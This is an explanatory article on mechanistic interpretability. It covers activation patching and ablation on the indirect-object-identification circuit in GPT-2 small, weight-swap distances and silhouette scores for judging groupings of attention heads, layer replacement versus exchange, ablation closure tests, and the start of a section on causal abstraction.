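# Judging mechanistic explanations by whether the components they group can be swapped

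## Circuits, activation patching and what an explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its behaviour by studying the computations inside it. A typical explanation assigns roles to parts of the network, such as one part that detects a repeated name and another that copies a name into the answer. These explanations are hard to check because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. Training sets the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes) automatically, and nobody writes down the resulting algorithm.

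One way to test a mechanistic explanation is to swap components or their values. If the explanation groups two components because they do the same job, replacing one with the other should barely change the network's output. If it assigns a certain piece of information to a component, overwriting that component's value with its value from another input should change the output predictably.

### The residual stream and the attention head

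Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. To compute the logits, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and a stack of layers modifies these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe transformers this way in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

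No layer replaces the stream. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ denotes the initial vectors. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention heads, which move information between token positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's term with another and run the rest of the network. These terms are activations, which change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

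An attention head does two things at each position $i$. It spreads a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier positions $j$, and then it writes a weighted sum of what it finds there:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's internal vectors, and softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The four $W$ matrices are the head's learned weights. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, appear only in the formula for $A$, so they determine which tokens the head "attends" to, meaning which tokens it gives a large weight. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head writes given those weights. Elhage and colleagues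 stress that these two halves are separable. Two heads can therefore match in their query-key part and differ completely in their output-value part, so a sensible swap test treats each half separately.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The running example is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A reader expects "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whom the sentence names twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the right name. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences for it from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

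Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. These figures compare only the two names. When every word the model might produce is counted, the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of many later studies to reuse the task, measured an accuracy of 79.7%. The task remains popular because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and researchers can compare their results with a large literature.

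A short algorithm solves the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Such a set of components, together with the connections among them, is called a circuit. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

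| Group | Heads | Reported job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Register the same repetition by another route, through what the previous-token heads wrote |
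| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pick up that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

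Twenty-six separate descriptions would be of little use. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that several components of a circuit often do similar work, and that grouping them gives a summary people can follow. Grouping also adds the claim that the members are alike in some respect.

The strength of the evidence for that likeness depends on the group. It is strong for the name movers. Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name token through each head's output-value matrix and checked whether that name's logit was among the five highest. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

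The backup heads are a looser collection. Wang and colleagues found them by accident, when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then picked the eight heads outside the other groups that had the largest direct effect on the output with the name movers disabled. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend to both names equally, one prefers the first "John", and one seems to follow the second. The eight are grouped because they matter in the same situation, which is a poor reason to expect them to be interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues leave the backup heads out of their comparison list, which has 18 heads in six groups.

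### One activation patch, step by step

The evidence for most of these roles comes from activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on another input. Wang and colleagues used it to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. Here is one of their experiments, applied to the example sentence.

1. Clean run. The model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The average logit difference on such sentences is 3.55 in this experiment.
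2. Counterfactual run. The model processes the same sentence with the first two names in the other order, "When John and Mary…", and the researcher stores the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads.
3. Patched run. The model processes the clean sentence again, but the stored outputs overwrite those of the four heads. Everything after them recomputes as usual.

In the patched run the logit difference is −0.99. With $M$ for the measure, $f(x)$ for the normal run and $f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})$ for the run in which the components $S$ take the stored values $\tilde h$, the effect of the patch is

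$$M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})) = 3.55 - (-0.99) = 4.54$$

"Mary" is the right answer to both sentences, yet after the patch the model makes John more than twice as probable as Mary. The two sentences repeat the same name and differ only in where that name first appears, so the S-inhibition heads must pass on information about position. The patch copies a signal to avoid the first name into the clean sentence, where Mary comes first, and this turns the name movers away from her.

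By changing the name, the position or both, Wang and colleagues filled in the remaining cases:

| Activations copied from a sentence like | Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John… John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob… Bob gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary… Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John and Mary… John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 |
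| Bob and Alice… Bob gave | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary and John… Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six numbers fairly well, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Position contributes 2.31 with a plus or minus sign, and the name contributes 0.99 (nothing if the name is unrelated). So the heads carry two signals, and position is the stronger. The position signal also seems to be relative, since activations from sentences with longer openings, but the same distance between the two mentions of the subject, did not change the logit difference.

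The direction of copying also matters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish noising from denoising. Noising copies from the counterfactual run into the clean one, as above, and tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies the other way and tests whether the clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If a later component works only when A and B are both intact, restoring A alone has no effect, so denoising misses A, though noising finds it. If the later component needs only one of them, noising A alone has no effect because B still works, and a researcher who runs only that test will conclude that A is irrelevant. The name movers and their backups are a real example of this second case, though the backups usually compensate only partially.

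A patch can only reveal what differs between the two inputs. Both sentences in the experiment above contain a duplicated name, so a component that only detects that some name occurs twice would have shown no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a measure, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But they warn that when a researcher denoises, the corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that simply damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look like a partial repair.

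### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation is patching meant to remove a component's contribution entirely. There are three usual choices for what to put in the component's place.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This can disrupt later components, which may rely on the usual size of that output and may never receive a zero in normal operation. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

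Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so what the ablation removes depends on the set. Averaging a name mover's output over many IOI sentences would remove the information about which name to write, but the head would still write names. Averaging a duplicate-token head's output over the same sentences would keep the duplication signal that the ablation is meant to remove, because every IOI sentence contains a duplicate. Wang and colleagues therefore used sentences with three different names and computed a separate average for each template, which removed the duplication while keeping the grammar fixed.

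Resampling ablation, also called noising, replaces the component's value with its value on another actual input. This tends to keep the network closer to states it reaches in ordinary use, and Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching with a chosen counterfactual over the other two. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of ablation can change which circuit a researcher recovers for the same model and task.

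### Four claims and the swaps that test them

An explanation such as "the name movers copy Mary to the output" usually combines several claims. It can claim that certain parts matter to the behaviour, that certain parts do the same job as each other, that a part carries a particular variable (such as the position of the first "John"), or that the whole arrangement computes a particular algorithm. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. For example, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers both matter, but they do different jobs. The negative name movers attend as the name movers do but write the opposite. If that description is right, swapping query-key weights between the two groups should do little harm, while swapping output-value weights should do a lot.

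For a network trained on ordinary text, there is no known correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. The closest substitute is an analysis by human experts, which is itself a hypothesis and often incomplete. Wang and colleagues, for example, studied only attention heads and left the MLPs running, but the model could not do the task at all when they disabled every MLP after the first layer. Haklay and colleagues add that two equally valid explanations may differ in framing or level of detail.

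Even an explanation that only lists a model's parts may have no single correct version. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched automatically for circuits in five Pythia language models, on a task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They drew the tokens from more common or less common bands of the vocabulary and collected 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, but those found on one band mostly worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Grading one of these circuits by how closely it matched another would have counted differences that did not affect the computation.

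Researchers can run a swap test without already knowing the correct explanation, because they need only a prediction from the proposed explanation and a network to test it on.

| Claim | Example from IOI | Swap | Prediction if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| These parts matter | The 26 heads perform the task | Ablate them; separately, ablate everything else | The logit difference collapses in the first case and survives in the second |
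| These parts do the same job | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 all copy the name they attend to | Put one head's weights in another's place | The model's output distribution hardly changes |
| This part carries this variable | The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the first "John" | Copy in the activation from an input where the variable has another value | The output changes as if that variable alone had changed |
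| The whole computes this algorithm | Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other | Make matching swaps in the network and in the algorithm, across all its variables | The two give the same output after every swap |

Researchers test the first prediction with scores for whole circuits, the second with a distance between heads, and the last two with the interchange intervention, which applies activation patching to the network and the algorithm together. Causal scrubbing also tests the claim about the algorithm. It makes only those swaps that should leave every value in the algorithm unchanged, then checks whether the network's behaviour is preserved, as Erik explains in a comparison of these methods on the Alignment Forum.

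## Swapping the weights of components said to do the same job

If the three name movers do the same job, GPT-2 small should behave about the same when one of them runs with another's weights. Haklay and colleagues used this idea to score whole groupings of heads.

They wanted the score for grading automated systems that explain circuits. Their main system is an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model Anthropic released in 2025. The agent studies the components of a known circuit one at a time, forming hypotheses, testing them with tools such as activation patching, and describing each component's role. Claude then uses the descriptions to sort the components into groups. In a simpler "one-shot" system, Claude gets a fixed batch of experimental results for each component and describes the component in a single pass. Comparing either system's groups with a published analysis is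 a doubtful way to grade them, partly because Claude could recite the IOI circuit from memory.

### The swap distance

For each pair of heads in the circuit, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the unmodified model on 40 examples of the task and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Swap the two heads' query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and run the examples again.
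3. Restore those matrices, swap the value and output matrices, which determine what a head writes, and run the examples once more.
4. Measure how far each swap moved the model's probabilities, and average the two results.

The measure in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If $P$ is the model's original distribution over next tokens $y$, $Q$ is the distribution after the swap, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

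$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad \text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

and the distance is the square root of the JSD. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose the model could only answer "Mary" or "John". A swap that lowers Mary's probability from 90% to 80% gives a distance of 0.12, and one that lowers it to 10% gives 0.73.

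The swap distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average over the two kinds of swap:

$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

The query and key matrices must be swapped together because only their product affects the attention pattern. For any invertible matrix $R$, changing $W_Q$ to $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ to $R^{-\top}W_K$ leaves the head's attention unchanged. Two heads with identical behaviour could therefore have different query matrices, and swapping only those would disrupt both heads. The value and output matrices must be swapped together for the same reason.

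Averaging the query-key and output-value results loses information. A distance of 0.25 could come from two swaps at 0.25 each, or from a nearly harmless query-key swap at 0.05 and a damaging output-value swap at 0.45. The second pattern would suggest that the two heads attend similarly but write different things, so anyone testing a specific explanation would do better to look at the two numbers separately.

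The distances do seem to reflect real structure in the best-studied circuit. When Haklay and colleagues plotted the distance from name mover 10.0 to every other head on their IOI list, the other two name movers were closer to it than the heads of any other group.

### The silhouette score

Once every pair of heads has a distance, the silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping fits those distances. For head $i$, let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own group. Let $b(i)$ be its mean distance to the members of whichever other group is nearest. The standard formula is

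$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the grouping's score is the average of $s(i)$ over all heads. A head scores close to 1 if its own group is much nearer than any other, 0 if its own group and the nearest other are equally far away, and less than 0 if another group is nearer than its own.

Take four heads with $d(A,B)=0.10$, $d(C,D)=0.20$ and every other distance 0.40. Here are the scores for two ways of pairing them up:

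| Head | $a$ and $b$ with {A,B}, {C,D} | $s$ | $a$ and $b$ with {A,C}, {B,D} | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 and 0.25 | −0.375 |
| B | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 and 0.25 | −0.375 |
| C | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.30 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mean | | 0.625 | | −0.31 |

The remaining pairing, {A,D} with {B,C}, also scores −0.31, so the three possible pairings average exactly 0. With more than two groups, random groupings score below zero on average, and they tend to score lower the more groups there are, because $b$ uses the *nearest* of the other groups while $a$ has to use the head's own. If there are six groups of similar size and they have nothing to do with the distances, a head's own group has only about a one in six chance of being the nearest, and the head's score is negative the other five times out of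 six.

### Scores on five tasks

Haklay and colleagues report silhouettes for IOI in two models and for three other tasks. In the acronym task, GPT-2 small must complete "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" with "O". In the coloured-objects task, GPT-2 Medium names the colour of an object from a list, and in the entity-tracking task, LLaMA-7B recalls which object is in a given box. For each task, they ran the component analysis three times and the grouping step five times per analysis, giving fifteen groupings.

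| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

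The expert groupings scored 0.30 to 0.49 higher than the random ones, which is decent evidence that swap distance reflects something the experts also saw. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the random groupings copy the group sizes of the systems' groupings rather than the experts'. The expert scores are also low in absolute terms. A head with a score of 0.21 is only 21% closer to its own group than to the nearest other one, and on coloured objects the experts' groups are barely distinguishable by this measure.

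The systems' average scores are near zero, except on entity tracking, where they are clearly negative. They are above the random baseline on every task, but this is little evidence of even weak structure, because a head alone in its group scores 0 by the usual convention. A system that grouped nothing would therefore do about as well as the agent does on average, and one that paired only the two closest heads could do slightly better.

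The same convention affects the expert grouping. In the published analysis of IOI in Pythia-160M, four of the seven groups contain a single head. Those four heads score 0, so the expert grouping could not score above 0.71 even if the other ten of its 14 heads were perfect. Its actual score of 0.10 means those ten average 0.14. A difference in silhouette between two groupings can therefore partly reflect how many groups, or how many single-head groups, each one has.

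The systems' best runs look more impressive. The agent's best grouping beat the experts' for Pythia-160M, and the best of both systems beat them on acronyms and, by a little, on coloured objects. The best one-shot grouping tied with them on IOI in GPT-2 small. But each "best" is the highest of fifteen attempts, and the experts have one. Fifteen independent draws from a normal distribution have an expected maximum about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The agent's scores on acronyms average −0.02 with a reported spread of 0.17. If that spread is a standard deviation, the best of fifteen should come out around 0.28 through ordinary variation, and the reported best is 0.30. (The fifteen are not fully independent, since each analysis feeds five groupings, so this is only a rough guide.)

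By the same calculation, the best of fifteen random groupings would reach only about 0.05 on acronyms, so the systems' top groupings probably don't fit the distances by chance alone. That doesn't make the systems better than the experts. Haklay and colleagues suggest that practitioners use the score to choose among runs, which seems sensible. But once a researcher has used the score to choose a run, it can't also serve as independent evidence that the run's grouping is right. That would require a different test, or at least fresh examples.

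### One-way replacement and two-way exchange

"Swap" can mean two things. A researcher can copy one head's weights over another's, leaving two copies of one head and none of the other, or exchange their weights, so that both heads survive in each other's places. Haklay and colleagues describe "swapping one component's weights with those of the other", which reads like an exchange. Their formula fits this reading because it has one value for each pair and kind of swap. Copying would give two values (A over B, and B over A) and require a rule for combining them. They never define the operation outright, so anyone reproducing the distances should check their published code first.

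Exchanging weights between two heads can leave the output unchanged even when the heads do opposite things. Suppose heads P and N sit in neighbouring layers and both attend to "Mary". P adds 3 to Mary's logit and N subtracts 2, for a total of +1. If they exchange output-value weights, P subtracts 2, N adds 3, and the total is still +1. Copying N's weights over P's gives −4, and copying P's over N's gives +6. Name movers and negative name movers are related in roughly this way, so the prediction that swapping their output-value weights should do a lot of harm is safe only for one-way replacement. The cancellation can't be complete in the real model, because the other name movers came out closer to 10.0 than the negative ones did.

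Two heads in the same layer are the extreme case. The layer adds up their outputs, so exchanging *all* the weights of 9.6 and 9.9 changes nothing, whatever the heads do. Swapping the query-key and output-value weights separately avoids this problem when the heads attend to different places, because exchanging only the output-value weights leaves each head with mismatched halves. The test can still miss a difference between heads that attend to the same places but write different outputs, since the sum of their outputs stays about the same after either swap.

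Evidence that the two kinds of swap really disagree comes from whole layers. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared them as ways of finding redundant layers to delete from a model. Write $M_{i\leftarrow j}$ for the model with layer $j$'s weights copied over layer $i$'s, and $M_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ for the model with the two exchanged. The distances are

$$d_{\text{replace}}(i,j) = \max\left\{\overline{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, M_{i\leftarrow j}),\; \overline{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, M_{j\leftarrow i})\right\}, \qquad d_{\text{exchange}}(i,j) = \overline{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, M_{i\leftrightarrow j})$$

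where $\overline{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over a set of prompts. On GPT-2 Medium the two agreed, with a smallest distance of about 0.036 either way. On newer models they often didn't:

| Model | Layer pairs tested | Below 0.10 by replacement | Below 0.10 by exchange | Smallest, replacement | Smallest, exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
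| Pythia-1.4B | 66 | 3 | 19 | 0.096 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-8B | 102 | 0 | 18 | 0.171 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 27 | 31 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Testing Qwen3-8B by exchange identifies 18 pairs of nearly interchangeable layers, while testing it by replacement identifies none. Deleting three layers of Qwen3-8B picked by exchange raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 10%, while deleting three picked by replacement raised it by 48%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods picked different layers, but deleting either set raised perplexity by about 40%.

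The gap is easiest to explain with two consecutive layers that add $g_i$ and $g_j$ to the residual stream, so that the model computes $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x + g_i(x))$. If neither layer reacts much to what the other adds, this is close to $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$, and exchanging the layers gives nearly the same result however different $g_i$ and $g_j$ are. Copying layer $j$ over layer $i$ gives roughly $x + 2g_j(x)$, which is close to the original only if $g_i(x)$ and $g_j(x)$ are similar. A small replacement distance is therefore stronger evidence that the layers do the same job than a small exchange distance, which shows only that their order doesn't matter.

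Garcia also measured how the gap between the two distances changed during training. In Pythia-1.4B, the average gap for adjacent layers rose unsteadily from 0.03 at random initialisation to 0.40 at the end of training. A plausible explanation is that layers become more specialised, and so harder to duplicate, while their order continues to matter little.

One-way replacement in both directions looks like a better default than swapping for testing whether heads share a function. It can still mislead, because two copies of a head may push the output too far even when the heads do the same thing and differ only in strength. Reporting the swap results as well would take little extra work.

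### Heads that matter little

Neither kind of swap is informative if the heads barely affect the output. Garcia tested five pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. In each pair, Garcia replaced the weights of one head at a time in one layer with those of the same-numbered head in the other. All 80 replacements gave a KL divergence below 0.005, which is a distance of about 0.04 or less on the Jensen–Shannon scale used above.

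Garcia concludes that the similarity between these layers is spread evenly across their heads, and suggests that head 14, the closest match in three of the five layer pairs, may do something generic. Another possible explanation is that no single head out of 384 matters much to general text. That would explain why all eighty pairs passed even though the pairing was more or less arbitrary, since training gives head 14 of layer 4 no special connection to head 14 of layer 5. Deleting each head and checking whether that also gives a KL below 0.005 would distinguish these explanations, but Garcia reports no such comparison for heads.

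Layers 4 and 5 are the most similar of the 276 layer pairs in GPT-2 Medium by replacement distance. Running layer 4's weights in both positions raised perplexity by 6.6%, while deleting layer 5 raised it by 5.1%. This supports the explanation that the swap does little damage because the model depends little on layer 5, rather than because the two layers do the same job.

More generally, swap distance partly measures importance. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia found a rank correlation of 0.78 between a pair's replacement distance and the damage done by deleting whichever of its two layers is less harmful to remove (0.62 for exchange distance). This correlation is useful for shrinking a model, but it is a confound when testing whether two components do the same job.

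The silhouette formula doesn't remove the confound, because it uses only relative distances. Suppose A and B do the same job, and swapping them gives a distance of 0.10. C and D do unrelated jobs, but both are so weak that swapping them gives a distance of 0.02. Every other distance is 0.30. The correct grouping, {A,B}, {C}, {D}, then scores 0.33, while the incorrect grouping, {A,B}, {C,D}, scores 0.80.

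The problem should be milder for Haklay and colleagues than for Garcia, since heads belong to a published circuit because they affect the task, and the swaps run on examples of that task. But heads within a circuit vary considerably in strength, and backup heads, which act mainly when others fail, would look interchangeable with almost anything. A simple safeguard would be to ablate every head as well, and to count a small swap distance as evidence only where ablation changes the output much more than the swap does. Suppose replacing a head with its partner moves the output by 0.03. If removing the head moves it by 0.30, the partner is plausibly doing the same job, but if removing the head also moves it by only 0.03, the swap provides no evidence of that.

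### Co-active heads and the ablation check

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) is mainly about an ablation check of this kind, but it starts with a sign that heads belong together that takes less compute to measure. For 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any token, which shows how sharply the head focuses. Heads that tended to focus sharply on the same inputs went into the same cluster. In what the study calls a closure test, Xu then removed a whole cluster by setting its heads' outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size.

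The models were OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, which are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. The loss in the table is high when the model gives the right next token a low probability, so removing a useful cluster should raise it.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random sets | Change in the right token's logit |
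|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, inputs where the cluster appeared | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural, other inputs | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

All four clusters in the ordinary transformers passed, though Xu calls the 25-head one a weak pass because it spans seven layers and mixes several kinds of head. The most striking result came from OLMo, where removing the five-head cluster did slightly more damage than removing all 16 heads of its layer (+1.85 against +1.78). On natural text, Pythia's loss hardly moved, but the correct token's logit fell by 3 and accuracy dropped from 28% to 21%, so one measure isn't enough.

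The OLMoE cluster failed, despite respectable evidence for it beforehand. Clustering all the natural-text inputs together had found nothing in this model, so Xu divided them into four sets by which experts they used. In one set, the clusters matched an independent labelling of the heads with a score of 0.19, while random divisions of the inputs averaged 0.09 and never exceeded 0.15. Yet removing the chosen cluster *improved* the model's loss, and improved it more on the inputs where the cluster had not appeared. The evidence of failure is slightly more mixed than Xu suggests. On the inputs where the cluster had appeared, removing it lowered the correct token's logit, which counts as damage by the study's own criteria, though Xu describes it as a change in the wrong direction. The conclusion that the cluster failed is based on the loss and on accuracy, which barely changed.

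There are other reasons to be cautious about the OLMoE result. The baseline has only five random sets, zero ablation is a harsh intervention, and the test covers a single mixture-of-experts model. Xu also used the independent labels to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test. Still, the result is an example of heads that resemble one another statistically without forming a group the model relies on.

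Passing the ablation check doesn't show that a cluster's members do the same job, either, since the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, which do different jobs, would pass together as one group. Showing that components share a function requires both the swap and the ablation.

Xu's results from earlier in training suggest that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to how much the model depends on that head. After 512 training steps, Pythia's previous-token heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a random position, but removing them did no harm. In OLMo after 1,000 steps, the heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet favour it, but removing them cut accuracy far more than removing random heads did. A query-key swap that leaves the output unchanged might therefore mean only that attention patterns don't yet matter much for those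 heads.

### Depth, coordinates and labels

Several more weaknesses of the weight-swap score follow from its definition. Haklay and colleagues, who call the score a proof of concept, do not measure any of these weaknesses.

A head's weights can only use information that earlier layers have written. The duplicate-token head 3.0, for example, reads a stream that three layers have modified, but in layer 0 its weights would receive raw token embeddings. A large swap distance between it and its fellow duplicate-token head 0.1 could reflect this mismatch rather than a difference in their jobs. Layers show a strong effect of this kind. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found a replacement distance of 2.60 between layers 0 and 1, and less than 0.10 for each of the 22 other adjacent pairs. Depth can also make a grouping look better than it is. The S-inhibition heads are all in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers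 are in 9 and 10. If nearby heads swap more easily than distant ones, grouping heads by layer alone might score quite well, and it would be a tougher baseline than random groups.

Two heads can also do the same job through different directions in the residual stream. For example, two heads might both signal a repeated name, but each write the signal in a direction that a different later head reads. A person would describe them the same way, but swapping their output-value weights would send each signal to the wrong later head. Moving the matrices in pairs prevents mismatches between a head's internal coordinates, but not mismatches in the residual stream, which all heads share. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) proposes to compare heads without swapping, by how much the subspaces spanned by their weights overlap, and evaluates such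 measures against the IOI groups. This has the same problem, because heads that do the same job in different directions would overlap little.

Similar function doesn't require similar weights. When Garcia averaged the weights of layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium and used the average in both places, the KL divergence was 1.85, about 51 times the divergence from replacing one layer with the other.

Haklay and colleagues have Claude group components separately for each token position, but a weight swap changes a head at every position at once. In the published entity-tracking circuit, head 11.23 belongs to three groups and head 12.23 to two. A single swap distance per pair can't represent a head with several jobs, and the silhouette formula works only if each item belongs to one group.

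The choice of examples also matters. Forty sentences from one task can show that two heads are interchangeable on that task, but the heads may still differ on everything else. Even among whole layers, the most similar pair can change with the text. In GPT-2 Medium, it was layers 4 and 5 on a mixed set of prompts that included code, dialogue and poetry, but layers 1 and 2 on WikiText-2, which is uniform English prose.

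The method leaves out MLPs, which have no query-key and output-value halves to swap. This would explain why Haklay and colleagues' silhouette results omit their sixth task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the expert analysis, all eight heads of that circuit form one group and four MLPs form the other, so without the MLPs there is no second group to compare with. A version of the test could replace whole MLPs, as Garcia replaces whole layers, but it would have the same problems with depth and with components that matter little.

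Finally, the score does not depend on how an explanation describes each group. If someone relabelled the name movers as heads that detect punctuation, or exchanged their description with that of the induction heads, every swap distance and silhouette would stay the same.

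## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention starts from a specific algorithm that the network might implement, so unlike a weight swap, it tests the description of a component. A researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether the two still give the same answer. The theory of causal abstraction defines what "matching" means and when an algorithm is a correct simplification of a network.

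### Intervening and translating in either order

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from the others. Both a short algorithm and a neural network fit this definition. The network's variables are its activations, and its mechanisms come from its weights. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism by setting the variable to a chosen value, and everything that depends on the variable is then recomputed.

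Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One possible algorithm computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher also needs a claim about where it stores $S$, say in a particular group of neurons. Two functions then link the network $N$ to the high-level model $H$. The function $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, so that a certain pattern in those neurons means $S = 9$. The function $\omega$ translates interventions, so that writing this pattern into the neurons corresponds to setting $S$ to 9. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers,

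$$\tau\big(\text{state of } N \text{ under } I\big) = \text{state of } H \text{ under } \omega(I)$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result (the left side) must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm (the right side).

Producing the same outputs on ordinary inputs is a much weaker requirement. An algorithm that computes $T = b + c$ and then adds $a$ gives the same sums as the first algorithm, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

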